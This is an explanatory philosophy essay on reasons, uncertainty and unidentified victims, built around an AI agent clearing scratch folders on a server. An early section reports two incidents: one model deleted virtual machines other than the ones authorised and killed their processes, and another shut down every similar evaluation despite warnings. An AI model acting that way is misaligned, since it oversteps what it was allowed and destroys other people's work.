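# How AI systems should act when they cannot identify who their actions affect

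## What does it mean not to know whom an action affects?

Some actions help or harm people whom the agent cannot identify. Ethicists have written a lot about such cases, mostly about doctors, governments and rescuers, and AI systems that act on their own now face them too. Suppose a research institute has put a software agent in charge of a shared server. The disk is nearly full, the manager has asked for more space, and the agent is about to delete every scratch folder that nobody has opened for thirty days. Past clean-ups give it good evidence that one of those folders holds a month's work that somebody still needs and has never copied elsewhere. The folders are labelled only with numbers, and the list matching numbers to names is gone, so the agent cannot tell who would lose their work.

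The agent acts on behalf of the manager, who is its principal. An affected party is anyone the deletion makes better or worse off. Affected parties include the users who get the freed space and people the agent has no record of, such as a co-author in another city who was waiting for the results.

Similar events have happened. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that family of models, describes an episode from the company's internal use in which a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The model did not find those names where it looked, so it substituted three other machines without asking and killed the processes running on them. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one of them might be lost. OpenAI adds that such behaviour remains rare in absolute terms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models,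 reported a case that affected more people. A researcher asked an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to end one evaluation on a server, and the model did so by taking down all similar evaluations, whoever was running them, despite specific warnings to be careful.

Carelessness explains both episodes well enough, and a more careful system would have asked first. The agent with the scratch folders is in a harder position because it has looked for the owner, found nothing to identify them, and still has to do something about the disk.

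### Four kinds of ignorance

"It cannot tell who" can describe quite different situations, and an argument that works in one of them may have no grip in another.

In the server case, the victim is a particular person, whom we can call Ann, but the agent doesn't know who she is. She owned the folder before the agent arrived, and the missing list would have included her name. The agent lacks only the information that identifies her, which it might find with one query or which might be permanently lost.

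Elsewhere chance has not yet settled who the victim will be, as when a faulty disk is going to destroy one user's files at random tonight. No list could name that user this afternoon. The difference is easy to miss because the numbers can look exactly the same. Imagine a vaccine against a fatal disease that fails in about one child in a thousand. If it fails in carriers of a rare gene, then the children who will die are already fixed, and a test would find them. If it fails through chance events in each child's body after the injection, a test has nobody to find. The doctor holding the syringe may have the same statistics in front of her either way. (Someone who thinks that earlier events determine everything that happens will reply that the chance was never real and that the victims were definite all along. For such a person this kind of ignorance is the first one over again, with a test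 that nobody could ever run.)

A third possibility is that who exists depends on the act. Kieran Setiya's *The Ethics of Existence* (2014) begins with a patient who learns from a doctor that a medical condition would affect any baby the patient conceived in the next two months. The patient could wait, but a child conceived later would come from a different egg and sperm and would, on most views, be a different child, so it is hard to name anyone for whom waiting is better. The example raises the question of whether the same person could have come into existence in different conditions, which McMahan's *It Might Have Been!* separates from the more familiar question of what keeps a person the same over time. More information about the present would not help, because the prospective parent could know everything about today's world and still have no particular child to think about.

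Finally, an AI system may not know whether its action affects anyone at all. For example, a folder on the server may belong to a test script whose output nobody has ever read. The system may also not know whether the thing it affects counts as someone. Anthropic says it is "highly uncertain" about the potential moral status of Claude and other language models, and it has let some of its models end distressing conversations in case they have welfare to protect. If another AI agent keeps its working notes in one of the scratch folders, the clean-up raises this doubt as well as the doubt about Ann.

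The advice to find out first who is affected clearly makes sense while Ann can be found, but it doesn't help with tonight's disk failure, where finding out is impossible and only prevention would help.

### Reasons, and what one ought to do

Much of the argument in later parts depends on what a reason is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) starts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's description of a normative reason as a consideration that counts in favour of acting in a certain way. It distinguishes this from a motivating reason, the consideration for which someone in fact acts, which may be a bad one. Reasons can also count against an action. If a joke is funny, that is a reason to tell it, and if it will embarrass someone in the room, that is a reason to keep quiet. Each is a *pro tanto* reason, which means that it has some weight but can be outweighed.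 What one ought to do overall depends on all the reasons together. If the embarrassment outweighs the fun, one ought not to tell the joke, though its being funny is still a reason in favour of telling it.

A moral reason is a kind of normative reason, such as the fact that an act would hurt someone or break a promise. Philosophers disagree about what makes a reason moral, but the discussion here doesn't depend on the answer. In the server case, the full disk and the manager's request favour deletion, while the loss to Ann is a moral reason against it. This reason binds the agent if it counts in the agent's case. Other reasons could still outweigh it, for instance if the full disk were about to stop a hospital's records system.

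According to the encyclopedia, reasons help to determine what an agent ought to do, and they are also what it is appropriate to consider when deliberating. In the joke example, the same fact can play both roles, because the speaker can see the person who will blush. In Ann's case, the fact that the folder is hers might help to make deleting it wrong, but the agent could not consider that fact, because nothing in its records connects the folder with her. Anyone who thinks a reason must be able to play both roles will doubt that this fact is a reason for the agent at all.

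### Prospects and outcomes

Even when nobody knows who will be hurt, it is possible to describe what each person stands to gain or lose. A person's prospect under an option is the set of outcomes the option might bring them, each with its probability. In the vaccine example, every child has the same prospect: a 0.999 chance of protection and a 0.001 chance of death.

Judging the vaccination *ex ante* means judging it by these prospects, before anyone knows the outcome. If the disease would otherwise kill every child, each child's prospect is far better with the vaccine than without it. Judging it *ex post* means looking at how people actually end up. If a million children get the vaccine, about a thousand will die. If the risks are independent, the chance that no child dies is 0.999 raised to the power of a million, which is effectively zero. So a policy can expose each person to a tiny risk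 and still be almost certain to kill someone. Much of the disagreement in this field is about whether the tiny individual risk or the near-certainty of death should guide the choice when another policy would avoid the deaths but impose some lesser harm on everybody.

A prospect depends on the evidence used to assess it. In the version in which the vaccine fails because of a gene, a doctor who has not run the test will assign every child the same probability, 0.001, although the outcome for a carrier is already settled. Two people with different evidence can therefore disagree about whether a policy is good for everyone ex ante, even if they share the same values.

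### Identified and statistical people

The usual terms for known and unknown victims go back to the American economist Thomas Schelling. His 1968 essay on the value of preventing deaths, *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, contrasts an individual life with a statistical life. If a six-year-old girl needs thousands of dollars for an operation to keep her alive until Christmas, he wrote, small donations will swamp the post office. If Massachusetts hospitals decline for lack of a sales tax, and slightly more patients die as a result, few people will offer money. Those extra patients are as real as the girl, but the public sees them only as a rise in the death rate.

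Later writers mostly say "identified" where Schelling said "individual". An identified person is someone the agent can pick out as a particular individual before acting, and a statistical person is someone who will be harmed or saved but is known only through numbers. In *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, Daniels (2012) gives the example of Terry Q., an identified victim who is lying injured in a wrecked car on a certain street corner. The matching statistical victim is the person who, judging by traffic records, will be in a similar crash tomorrow. Daniels requires only a very minimal form of identification, so a rescuer need not know Terry's name.

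It is unclear how little an AI system can know about a person and still count as having identified her. Suppose the agent works out that the live folder is number 17. It now has a designator for Ann, a name or description that picks a person out, in "the owner of folder 17". That description fits only Ann, but "the person who will crash tomorrow at Main Street" may also fit exactly one person, and that person was supposed to be the standard example of a statistical victim. If any description that fits one person is enough, hardly anyone is merely statistical, but if the agent needs a face or a conversation, many people to whom it can send a warning will count as unidentified.

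Schelling's two terms also sort people by what the decision-maker knows about them, regardless of why the decision-maker doesn't know more, so one term can cover several of the four kinds of ignorance. Carriers of the rare gene are statistical people until somebody runs the test, and the children who will be harmed by pure chance are statistical people too.

### Two distinctions that both go by "objective"

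Philosophers use the word "objective" for reasons in two unrelated ways, and both of them matter for Ann.

One distinction between reasons concerns information. Fact-relative reasons depend on how things are, whatever the agent knows, while evidence-relative reasons depend on what the agent's evidence supports. The terms come from Derek Parfit's book *On What Matters*. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine illustrates them with someone who takes candy from a baby for amusement, unaware that it contains a deadly poison. Given all the facts, this person has saved the child's life, but they have behaved badly given what they believed. Now suppose they let the baby keep the candy because they failed to take in a warning on the wrapper. That act is wrong relative to both the evidence and the facts, even though it would have been fine had their beliefs been true. Many writers call fact-relative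 reasons "objective" and reasons that depend on the agent's outlook "subjective". Whether an agent can be bound by a fact it could not have known is a separate dispute.

The other use concerns who has the reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* entry on agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons illustrates it with a phone call. Perhaps I have reason to ring a friend because the call would make someone happy. In that case it is incidental that she is my friend, and a call that pleased a stranger as much would do equally well. The principle behind the reason is:

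For any person *p* and any act *A*, if *A* will make someone happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.

Or perhaps it matters that she is *my* friend:

For any person *p* and any act *A*, if *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.

In the second principle, the letter *p*, which stands for the agent, appears again in the "if" clause. This makes the reason agent-relative, meaning that it refers back to whoever has it. A reason without that reference is agent-neutral. This version of the distinction is Thomas Nagel's. He at first called agent-neutral reasons "objective" and agent-relative ones "subjective", which is how the same two words came to be used for two different questions.

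The server shows that the answers vary independently. Each cell of the table holds a possible reason against deleting folder 17.

| | Depends on the facts | Depends on the agent's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-neutral | Deletion will destroy someone's work. | The logs make it likely that deletion will destroy someone's work. |
| Agent-relative | Deletion will destroy the work of the agent's own principal. | The logs make it likely that deletion will destroy the work of the agent's own principal. |

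Suppose the folder belongs to the manager, but every log indicates that it belongs to a stranger. Given the facts, the agent has an agent-relative reason to spare the folder, the kind an assistant has for protecting its own client. The evidence supports only an agent-neutral reason, one that would apply whoever owned the folder.

A constraint is a moral bar on harming someone even when the harm would produce more good. A constraint against assault, for example, forbids me to assault one person even if that would stop two other assaults. Constraints are best defined by what they forbid, not by whether the reasons behind them refer to the agent. They can seem agent-relative, since each of us seems to have a special concern with what we do ourselves. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* distinguishes moral theories in roughly these terms. Simple consequentialism,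 on which our one moral aim is that things go as well as possible, makes every moral reason agent-neutral, and deontology denies that. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a principle that an act's being a violent assault is a reason not to do it. This principle is agent-neutral in form because it doesn't refer back to the agent, yet it gives nobody a reason to reduce the total number of assaults.

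The same entry also warns that a reason can mention a particular person without being agent-relative, which may be its most important warning for this report. "This would ruin Ann's work" mentions Ann but not the agent, so it could be a reason for anyone in a position to ruin it. Neither of the two distinctions captures whether a reason is about a particular individual.

The agent must still decide whether to delete. Its evidence supports a reason that concerns someone or other, namely that whoever owns the live folder will lose a month's work. There may also be a reason that concerns Ann in particular, with her thesis and her deadline. Some philosophers would say that the second reason is only the first with a name filled in. Others think that concern for an individual requires some real contact with her. Setiya (2020), in *Ignorance, Beneficence, and Rights*, calls this contact personal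 acquaintance. He argues that the reasons at stake in killing and letting die depend on it, and that not knowing who will die makes a difference to the ethics of killing. The agent has a folder number and is acquainted with nobody, so it is an open question whether a reason that concerns Ann binds it when it cannot pick her out.

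## Does a reason bind an agent that cannot know about it?

The agent on the shared server may never find out that folder 17 is Ann's. If it deletes the folder, she loses a month's work. Philosophers disagree about whether the fact that the work is hers counts against deleting it when the agent cannot know this. Their disagreement is usually part of a more general one about what the word "ought" depends on.

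Objectivists hold that what an agent ought to do depends on all the facts, including those nobody has discovered. G. E. Moore and Judith Jarvis Thomson defended this view in the twentieth century, and Peter Graham gives it a qualified defence in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*. Perspectivists hold that what an agent ought to do depends on the agent's perspective. Michael Zimmerman and Errol Lord hold this view, as does Kiesewetter (2011) in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*.

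Kiesewetter rejects the suggestion that both sides are right about different senses of "ought", because someone who is deciding what to do needs a single sense. A doctor can consistently believe that she ought to give a drug relative to one body of information and ought not to relative to another, but she can't rationally intend both to give it and to withhold it. The dispute is about the "ought" in the conclusion she acts on. Graham likewise thinks that a conscientious person who wonders what it would be wrong to do is asking one question.

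In Graham's main example, Gomez is looking for her wallet, and Chen can help by turning on the light. All of Chen's evidence indicates that flipping the switch will do nothing else, but somebody has wired it to a bomb that will kill twenty people. Perspectivists generally say that Chen does nothing wrong by flipping it. Objectivists say that she acts wrongly but deserves no blame, much like someone who takes the wrong coat from a cloakroom because it looks exactly like their own. Graham adds that Chen would deserve blame for leaving the switch alone, since as far as she can tell she would be refusing to help for no reason.

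Perspectivists disagree about whether an agent's obligations depend on its beliefs or its evidence. Kiesewetter chooses evidence, because otherwise people could escape an obligation by failing to believe an inconvenient truth. For him, the available evidence is whatever a person would take into account if she used her rational capacities properly. On this view, a software agent could not escape an obligation by ignoring access logs it already had.

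### The drug case and the miners

Chen has no idea that anything is wrong, but the most damaging cases for objectivism involve people who know exactly what they don't know. In the best known, which Frank Jackson published in 1991, a physician named Jill is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill him, but Jill can't tell which.

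Smith (2022), in *Moral Decision Guides*, sets out the case with numbers from Zimmerman, on which a complete cure is worth 50, partial relief 40, no treatment 0 and death −100. The safe drug is then worth 40. Each of the other two has an expected value of ½ × 50 + ½ × (−100) = −25. (Death surely ought to score far worse than −100 if clear skin scores 50, but even on these numbers the gamble is worse than leaving John untreated.)

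The miners case has the same structure. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) discusses a version in which flood water threatens ten miners, who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the right one, all ten miners live, and if they block the wrong one, all ten drown. If they block neither, both shafts half fill and only the miner lowest down drowns. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves five people on average, while blocking neither saves nine for certain. Blocking a shaft would save more people on average only if the rescuers were more than 90 per cent sure which shaft the miners were in.

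Nearly everyone agrees that Jill should give drug A and that the rescuers should leave both shafts open. But Jill knows that drug A is not the best treatment given all the facts, because one of the others would cure John. Objectivism seems to imply that she ought to give the drug that would cure him, whichever it is.

Moore thought that people who are uncertain can be justified in saying they ought to do something if it is probably the best act, even if they turn out to be mistaken. This doesn't help Jill, who is certain that drug A is not best. Kolodny and MacFarlane doubt that it works even in ordinary cases of uncertainty. A driver coming to a blind crossing on a country road may be almost sure that the way is clear and that speeding through would therefore be best, but she still ought to slow down. If the only hazard were an equally unlikely mud puddle, she could drive on. The probabilities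 and the ranking of the outcomes are the same in both cases, so it must also matter how bad the worst outcome is.

Kiesewetter goes further and argues that objectivism guides people badly, which is worse than not guiding them at all. Rational people intend to do what they believe they ought to do. If Jill is an objectivist, she can work out that she ought not to give drug A, since giving it would stop her from giving the cure. She would then have to intend not to give it, and would end up running a one-in-two risk of killing a man to treat a rash.

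The miners case also raises a puzzle in logic. The rescuers plainly ought to block neither shaft. But if the miners are in shaft A, the rescuers ought to block shaft A, and if the miners are in shaft B, the rescuers ought to block shaft B. Since the miners are in one or the other, it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block A or ought to block B. Kolodny and MacFarlane respond by rejecting the general rule that lets us infer "q" from "if p then q" together with "p". Roughly, the first conditional describes what to do supposing that the miners are in shaft A, and that may be true even though the rescuers cannot act on it.

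### How objectivists reply

Objectivists traditionally reply that Jill would deserve blame for gambling with John's life, but that it doesn't follow that she ought to give drug A. This reply leaves it unclear how Jill is supposed to arrive at the choice that everyone recommends.

In his 2010 article on moral obligation, as Smith describes it, Graham tries to fill the gap by pointing out that some wrongs are more serious than others. Killing John would be a far graver wrong than leaving him partly cured, so a conscientious doctor will accept the certainty of a minor wrong to avoid a large risk of a grave one. Graham thinks people who say that Jill "ought" to give drug A are using the "ought" of means and ends. The devil uses the word in the same sense when he tells himself that he ought to cause a plague instead of an earthquake because the plague will bring more suffering.

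Smith objects that this makes the advice depend on what Jill happens to want. A doctor who cared nothing about morality would still be morally required to choose the safe drug on the same evidence. Graham later replaced the agent's actual goals with those of a morally conscientious person, and Smith answers that this ideal is already a moral one. She seems right. Her own view puts principles about what is objectively right at the top and, below them, a set of moral decision guides for people who lack the facts.

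Still, Graham has a good reply to anyone who concludes that an objective theory can't be used under uncertainty. He imagines a selfish person who accepts hedonism, the view that well-being depends only on pleasure and pain. This person can estimate the pleasure and pain in each possible outcome, apply a reasonable decision theory and act on the result. Nobody would infer from this that well-being itself depends on evidence. A moral theory could work the same way. It would determine how bad each wrong is, and the agent would use decision theory to choose under uncertainty.

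Other objectivists agree that Jill ought to give drug A. They say that giving a drug she can't tell from a poison is reckless, and that this recklessness is one of the facts that determine what she ought to do. Kiesewetter doubts that this weighing makes sense. If the fact that drug C cures already counts in favour of giving it, it is odd to count Jill's ignorance of that fact against giving it.

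### What a better-informed adviser should say

Perspectivists have more trouble with advice from someone who knows the facts. Suppose the rescuers have decided that they ought to leave both shafts open, and an adviser who knows where the miners are tells them, "No, you ought to block shaft A." The adviser seems to be correcting them, but if "ought" depends on the rescuers' evidence, they were right and the adviser is wrong. Thomson made the point by describing how she gives moral advice. She thinks it is her job to find out the facts, as well as what the person asking believes.

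An old reply, dating back to H. A. Prichard, is that giving the advice changes the evidence and so makes the advice true. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that the adviser and the rescuers appear to disagree, yet on this account their claims would be compatible because they concern different bodies of evidence. Kiesewetter calls the old reply a confession of failure because it treats the adviser's statement as false when he makes it.

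His own solution is that what Jill ought to do at noon depends on the evidence that will be available to her at noon. If an adviser tells her at eleven that drug C is the cure, then "you ought to give C" is literally true, because by noon she will have the evidence for it. If the adviser is out of earshot, she ought to give drug A, and the adviser can only regret it. She also ought to give drug A if she has good reason to distrust the adviser, but if her distrust is unreasonable, she ought to give C, since she has the evidence and is failing to use it.

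An uncomfortable result of this view is that a bystander who knows that C is the cure and keeps it to himself could truly say that Jill ought to give A. Kiesewetter thinks the remark would be true but misleading, because people who say what someone ought to do imply that they are using the best information they could give that person.

This account also explains why an agent should keep looking for information. If Jill knows that a colleague in the room can identify the cure, she should say that she doesn't yet know what she ought to do, rather than conclude that she ought to give drug A. The server agent is in the same position as long as the manager might have a copy of the missing list.

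Advice is also a problem for objectivists. Kolodny and MacFarlane describe an adviser who doesn't know where the miners are but knows how the water will flow. If the rescuers leave both shafts open, a clay wall will collapse and seal shaft A, and all the water will go into shaft B. If they block B, all the water will go into A. If they block A, the sandbags will give way, the water will divide between the shafts, and one miner will drown whichever shaft they are in. He tells the rescuers that they ought to block A, which guarantees nine survivors. The advice is good, even though he knows that blocking A isn't the best choice given all the facts, because one of the other options would save all ten. Advice seems to depend on the best information that can reach the agent in time, which is closer to Kiesewetter's view than to objectivism.

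Knowing what one objectively ought to do may not settle the matter either. In *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, Muñoz and Spencer argue against the common intuition that objective "oughts" have more authority whenever we know them. They rely on a monotonicity principle, roughly that if you ought to do something, you ought to do whatever it necessarily involves. In the original miners case, blocking the correct shaft involves blocking a shaft, so the rescuers can know that they objectively ought to block one. Yet they would be very foolish to act on that knowledge.

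### When the doctor does not know which patient

Now suppose Jill's two patients, Bea and Cal, have the same skin complaint. A weak drug would relieve either of them. A strong drug would completely cure one and kill the other, because one of them lacks an enzyme. The laboratory discovered this but then mixed up the samples, and Jill has to prescribe before it can repeat the test. She understands both drugs perfectly but doesn't know which patient the strong one would kill.

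With the same values as before, added across the two patients, her options look like this:

| | If Bea is vulnerable | If Cal is vulnerable | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak drug to both | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Strong drug to Bea, weak to Cal | −60 | 90 | 15 |
| Weak drug to Bea, strong to Cal | 90 | −60 | 15 |
| Strong drug to both | −50 | −50 | −50 |

Suppose Bea is in fact the vulnerable one. For an objectivist, the fact that the strong drug would kill her is a full-strength reason not to give it to her, and no such reason applies to Cal. On this view, Jill ought to give Bea the weak drug and Cal the strong one. If she plays safe and gives both the weak drug, she acts slightly wrongly, and Cal misses a complete cure.

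Perspectivists say that Jill ought to give both patients the weak drug. Bruno (2025), in *Perspectivism and Rights*, describes perspectivism as a filter, on which a fact can be a reason for someone to act only if that person has epistemic access to it. Jill has no access to the fact that the strong drug would kill Bea, so that fact is not a reason for her. She does know that it would kill one of the two patients and that each has an even chance of being the one killed. These facts are enough to rule out the strong drug, but they give her the same reason to protect Cal, who was never in danger, as to protect Bea.

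Lord supports the filter by arguing, in Bruno's summary, that if we ought to do something, it must at least be possible for us to do it for the right reasons. Jill could give Bea the weak drug and Cal the strong one, but only by a lucky guess, and she couldn't do it *because* the strong drug would kill Bea. An objectivist might answer that Jill is able to act on such a reason and lacks only the information, since she would act on it as soon as the laboratory rang with a name. I suspect that people who find Lord's argument convincing already think that an agent must be able to use a reason at the time.

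Graham points out that perspectivists such as Zimmerman and Kiesewetter usually make an exception for facts about which options an agent has, which count whatever the agent knows. *The misplaced if not erroneous nature of many obligation attributions* (2025) defends the more radical thesis that a person's knowledge and ignorance determine which options they have, and concludes that many unconditional claims about what someone is obliged to do are misplaced. On that view, it is doubtful whether "give the strong drug to the one who can tolerate it" is an option for Jill. She can give it to Bea or to Cal, but she can't set out to give it to whichever of them would survive.

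### Discounting a reason by its probability

On an intermediate view, the fact that the strong drug would kill Bea is a reason against giving it to her, whether or not Jill knows it. But Jill should be guided by her evidence that some such reason exists and about where it applies. Kiesewetter mentions a view of this sort in a footnote, on which reasons could be independent of the agent's perspective while "ought" depends on it, if facts about the perspective stop unknown reasons from contributing to what the agent ought to do. In *What We Together Do*, an early draft that contains a version of the miners case, Parfit (1988) likewise treats objective rightness as a moral theory's ideal and says that in practice we should aim at what is right given what we have reason to believe.

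The simplest way to let a possible reason guide a choice is to multiply its weight by the probability that it applies. Parfit calculates the expected goodness of an act this way. If an act has a ½ chance of saving twenty people and a ⅕ chance of causing five deaths, its expected goodness is 20/2 − 5/5, or nine lives.

The same method works for Bea. If the strong drug would kill her, it would leave her 140 points worse off than the weak one, at −100 instead of 40. The probability of this is one half, so the possible reason against giving her the strong drug weighs 70. If the strong drug would cure her, also with a probability of one half, it would leave her 10 points better off than the weak one, so the possible reason for giving it weighs 5. The balance is 65 against giving her the strong drug, and the calculation for Cal is the same.

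Objectivists can do much the same thing with wrongness. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, following Graham, suggests that a person who lacks the facts could minimise the expected serious wrongness of what she does. If we measure the seriousness of a wrong in John's case by how far the result falls short of the best treatment, the safe drug is certain to involve a wrong of size 10. Each of the other drugs has an even chance of involving no wrong or one of size 150, which averages 75. The difference is again 65, because measuring from the best result in each state of the world subtracts the same amount from every option. The two methods can only give different results if killing is a worse wrong than the loss it causes, as many deontologists believe, and in that case the safe drug's advantage is larger.

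When it is unclear who the victim is, the discounted reasons concerning each possible victim can add up to full weight. If Jill gives both patients the strong drug, the reasons concerning Bea and Cal each have half their full weight. Together they amount to one whole death, which is what will happen. Suppose similarly that the server holds forty old folders and that exactly one of them, with equal probability, is in use. The reason to spare any particular folder has a fortieth of its full weight, so deleting one at random to free some space may be defensible. The reason against deleting all forty has the full weight of a month's lost work, just as it would if the agent knew the owner's name.

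This result depends on adding the discounted reasons together. Anyone who thinks each person's claim should be considered separately will find only small claims. The result also assumes that a reason the agent knows only to exist has as much force as one of the same size and probability whose content the agent knows, which Setiya denies.

### Does the dispute change any choice?

The dispute makes hardly any practical difference in the cases so far. On either view, Jill gives John drug A, the rescuers leave the shafts open, Chen flips the switch, and Bea and Cal both get the weak drug. If the server agent could move all forty folders to slower storage with a small loss of speed, it should do that, whether the reason is to avoid the risk of a grave wrong or that this is the right act on the evidence. Kiesewetter's reckless objectivist would choose differently, but no objectivist recommends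 that choice.

The theories do differ in what they imply after something has gone wrong. Parfit notes that critics have faulted utilitarians for saying that Hitler's parents acted wrongly in having a child. He thinks the claim sounds absurd because people hear blame in it, when it means only that the act would have been wrong if the parents had known the consequences. If objective wrongness means only that, a perspectivist could accept it and prefer another word for it.

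Rights are harder for a perspectivist to deal with by choosing another word. In one of Bruno's examples, Sam wants to read the diary of his flatmate Rayan, who has never agreed to it. Rayan's identical twin, whom Sam has never heard of, poses as Rayan and gives him permission. On Sam's evidence, he may read the diary. Yet Rayan surely has a right that Sam not read it. That right would give Sam an obligation not to read it, and so presumably a reason not to. But a perspectivist can't accept that Sam has this reason, because it depends on a fact he has no way of knowing.

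Zimmerman's solution is that people have no right against the harm itself, only a right that others not expose them to a risk of it, as judged on the evidence those others have. Bruno thinks this gives people too few rights, since Rayan would lose the right to privacy through somebody else's trick. It also gives people some strange rights. A patient, Fang, has a fatal allergy to penicillin and can't explain this to a foreign doctor, whose evidence supports giving it to her. If her right to good treatment depends on his evidence, she has a right to be given penicillin, even though it will kill her.

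Bruno prefers to say that there are rights of both kinds and that violating them calls for different remedies. A person who exposes someone to an unjustified risk shows disrespect and owes an apology, even if no harm results. A person who causes the harm owes compensation. Suppose Jill gives Cal the strong drug on a whim and it cures him. She owes him only an apology. If she gives it to Bea on a whim and Bea dies, she owes an apology and also compensation, which can only go to Bea's family. If the laboratory had wrongly reported that the drug was safe for Bea, and Jill had taken proper care in relying on the report, there would be a loss to compensate but no disrespect to apologise for.

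Bruno gives up the principle that every obligation comes with a reason, so that people can still have rights that others can't know about. On his view, Sam has an obligation to Rayan that gives him no reason to leave the diary alone. Bruno admits that this has costs, and an obligation that gives no reason seems odd. But Rayan can still demand that Sam stop, and ask for an explanation or compensation later. If Ann has a right of this kind, the server agent has something to do before it deletes her folder, even though it can't find her. It can keep a backup for a while and a record of what it removed, so that she can get her work back if she turns up.

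## Are reasons to help a particular person different from reasons to help whoever it is?

The sums for Bea and Cal multiplied each patient's possible reason by its probability and added the results. Many people's reasons don't feel like that. A mother searching a wrecked train is looking for her daughter, and it would be odd to tell her that she has a hundredth of a reason to save each of a hundred passengers. The girl is *her* child, and she knows the girl. Neither is true of a stranger with the same evidence, and ignorance affects the two differences in different ways.

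### Your child is on one of two boats

Parfit introduced the terms "agent-relative" and "agent-neutral" and first applied them to whole moral theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he called a theory agent-neutral if it gives everyone the same aims and agent-relative if it gives different people different aims. Egoism, for example, is agent-relative because it tells each of us to promote our own well-being. Nagel's version of the distinction gives the same results as long as every reason is a reason to promote something. The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed a test that doesn't use Nagel's general principles. A reason is agent-relative if nobody can state it fully without a pronoun that refers back to the agent, as in "it would help *his* children".

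Suppose two boats are sinking and you can reach only one. Six people are on the left boat and four on the right. Your child is one of the ten, but you don't know which boat they are on. Your reason to save your child passes Pettit's test whichever boat the child is on, so you still have that reason. Your ignorance affects only how strongly it favours one boat over the other.

Count each life as 1, and let *w* be the extra weight that you may give to your own child's life. The value of reaching each boat then depends on how likely the child is to be there:

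| Chance that your child is on the right | Left boat | Right boat | The right boat wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 6 + 0.6*w* | 4 + 0.4*w* | never |
| 50 per cent | 6 + 0.5*w* | 4 + 0.5*w* | never |
| 70 per cent | 6 + 0.3*w* | 4 + 0.7*w* | *w* is more than 5 |
| 90 per cent | 6 + 0.1*w* | 4 + 0.9*w* | *w* is more than 2.5 |
| 100 per cent | 6 | 4 + *w* | *w* is more than 2 |

If your child is equally likely to be on either side, the extra weight you give your child cancels out, so a devoted parent and an impartial stranger should both go left. If you know only that your child is one of the ten, the chance that the child is on the right is 40 per cent, because four of the ten are there, and devotion strengthens the case for going left. If that chance is 70 per cent, the parent and the stranger should choose differently only if the child's extra weight exceeds five ordinary lives.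 A parent who would sacrifice any number of strangers for the child would go right whenever the chance was even slightly above 50 per cent.

So partiality doesn't require knowing where someone is, and it may not even require knowing the person. Suppose a sperm donor learns that one of the ten is a biological daughter he didn't know he had. "She is *my* daughter" passes Pettit's test as well for him as for a father who raised her, though the donor may wonder whether it gives him anything like the same reason. Conversely, a passer-by who sees a stranger struggling in the water may feel a strong reason to save *her*, and this reason doesn't refer back to the passer-by. If the father and the passer-by share something that the donor lacks, it must be some kind of contact with the person.

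### David and the five strangers

The debate about that contact grew out of a debate about numbers. In his 1977 article *Should the Numbers Count?*, John Taurek imagined having a drug that could save either five strangers, who each need a fifth of it, or David, who needs it all. Taurek knows and likes David, and thinks it would be permissible to give him the drug. But he thought that liking someone is too weak a reason to cancel a moral requirement, so a requirement to save five strangers instead of a sixth would still apply if the sixth were David. Taurek concluded that there is no such requirement, even when all six are strangers. He would then toss a coin to give each of them an even chance, and would do the same if there were fifty people on one side.

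Taurek also argued from what David could do for himself. If the drug belonged to David, he could take it and let the five die, and Taurek thought that whatever David may do for his own sake, someone else may do for David's sake. He used the same reasoning in a case where one person would lose an arm and another would lose their life. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that Taurek relied on an ambiguity in the idea of taking the same interest in someone's welfare as they take in it themselves. We may care about a person as much as they care about themselves, but only if we love them deeply, and here the person is a stranger.

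Both of Taurek's arguments rest on a view about empathy. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, he would save the five in one room before the one in another, because five are worth more to him than one. But he cares about a man losing his arm because of what the loss means to that man, and nobody suffers the combined loss of five people. Most philosophers reject his conclusion that numbers don't count. His explanation of why each person matters is also hard to apply to anonymous people, because an agent can hardly take up the point of view of someone it knows nothing about.

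Pummer (2022), in *Saving the Many or the Few*, accepts that friendship makes it permissible to favour a friend, and asks how slight a connection could do the same. He suggests that waving to each other on the way to work might be enough, or that shared history may not be needed, as in love at first sight. He then describes a case with no connection, in which three strangers are drowning a mile to the west and one stranger a mile to the east. You can send a rescue team in either direction, and you know nothing else. Pummer says you seem to have no basis for favouring the one. He adds that much charitable giving is like this, since donors often know only that one charity saves three lives for what another spends to save one.

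Pummer also considers the argument that saving the one cannot be wrong because it wrongs nobody. He replies that each of the three could ask why you let three people die to save that person but did not let just one die to save her. She could ask this whether or not you had ever seen her face.

### Why nobody loves the shortest spy

In *Love and the Value of a Life* (2014), Kieran Setiya considers a man who saves his drowning wife ahead of strangers. He argues that her being human is enough to justify the special weight the man gives her. If so, a complete stranger could rationally give her needs the same weight. Setiya doesn't think anyone has to respond this way, and he thinks saving the greater number can also be rational. His conclusion is therefore weaker than Taurek's, since it leaves open whether numbers matter in themselves.

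If being human is enough for someone to be helped for her own sake, the single stranger a mile to the east qualifies too. Yet it seems wrong to send the team there "for her sake" when nobody knows who she is. In *Other People*, Setiya (2023) explains that concern for an individual as such requires personal acquaintance, as love does.

The shortest spy, a stock example in the philosophy of language, helps to show why. If no two spies are exactly the same height, "the shortest spy" picks out one person. You can work out truths about that person and even hope that they come to no harm, but you can't love them on the basis of the description. If the shortest spy happens to be your neighbour, you might love her without realising that she is the shortest spy, but then you love her because you know her. Setiya holds that we can't love anyone we know only by a schematic description.

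On this view, someone who faces one drowning stranger can respond to *her*, and may save her even if three others drown out of sight. The person sending the rescue team can't respond to anyone in particular. They can only be concerned that people survive, and on that basis three survivors are better than one.

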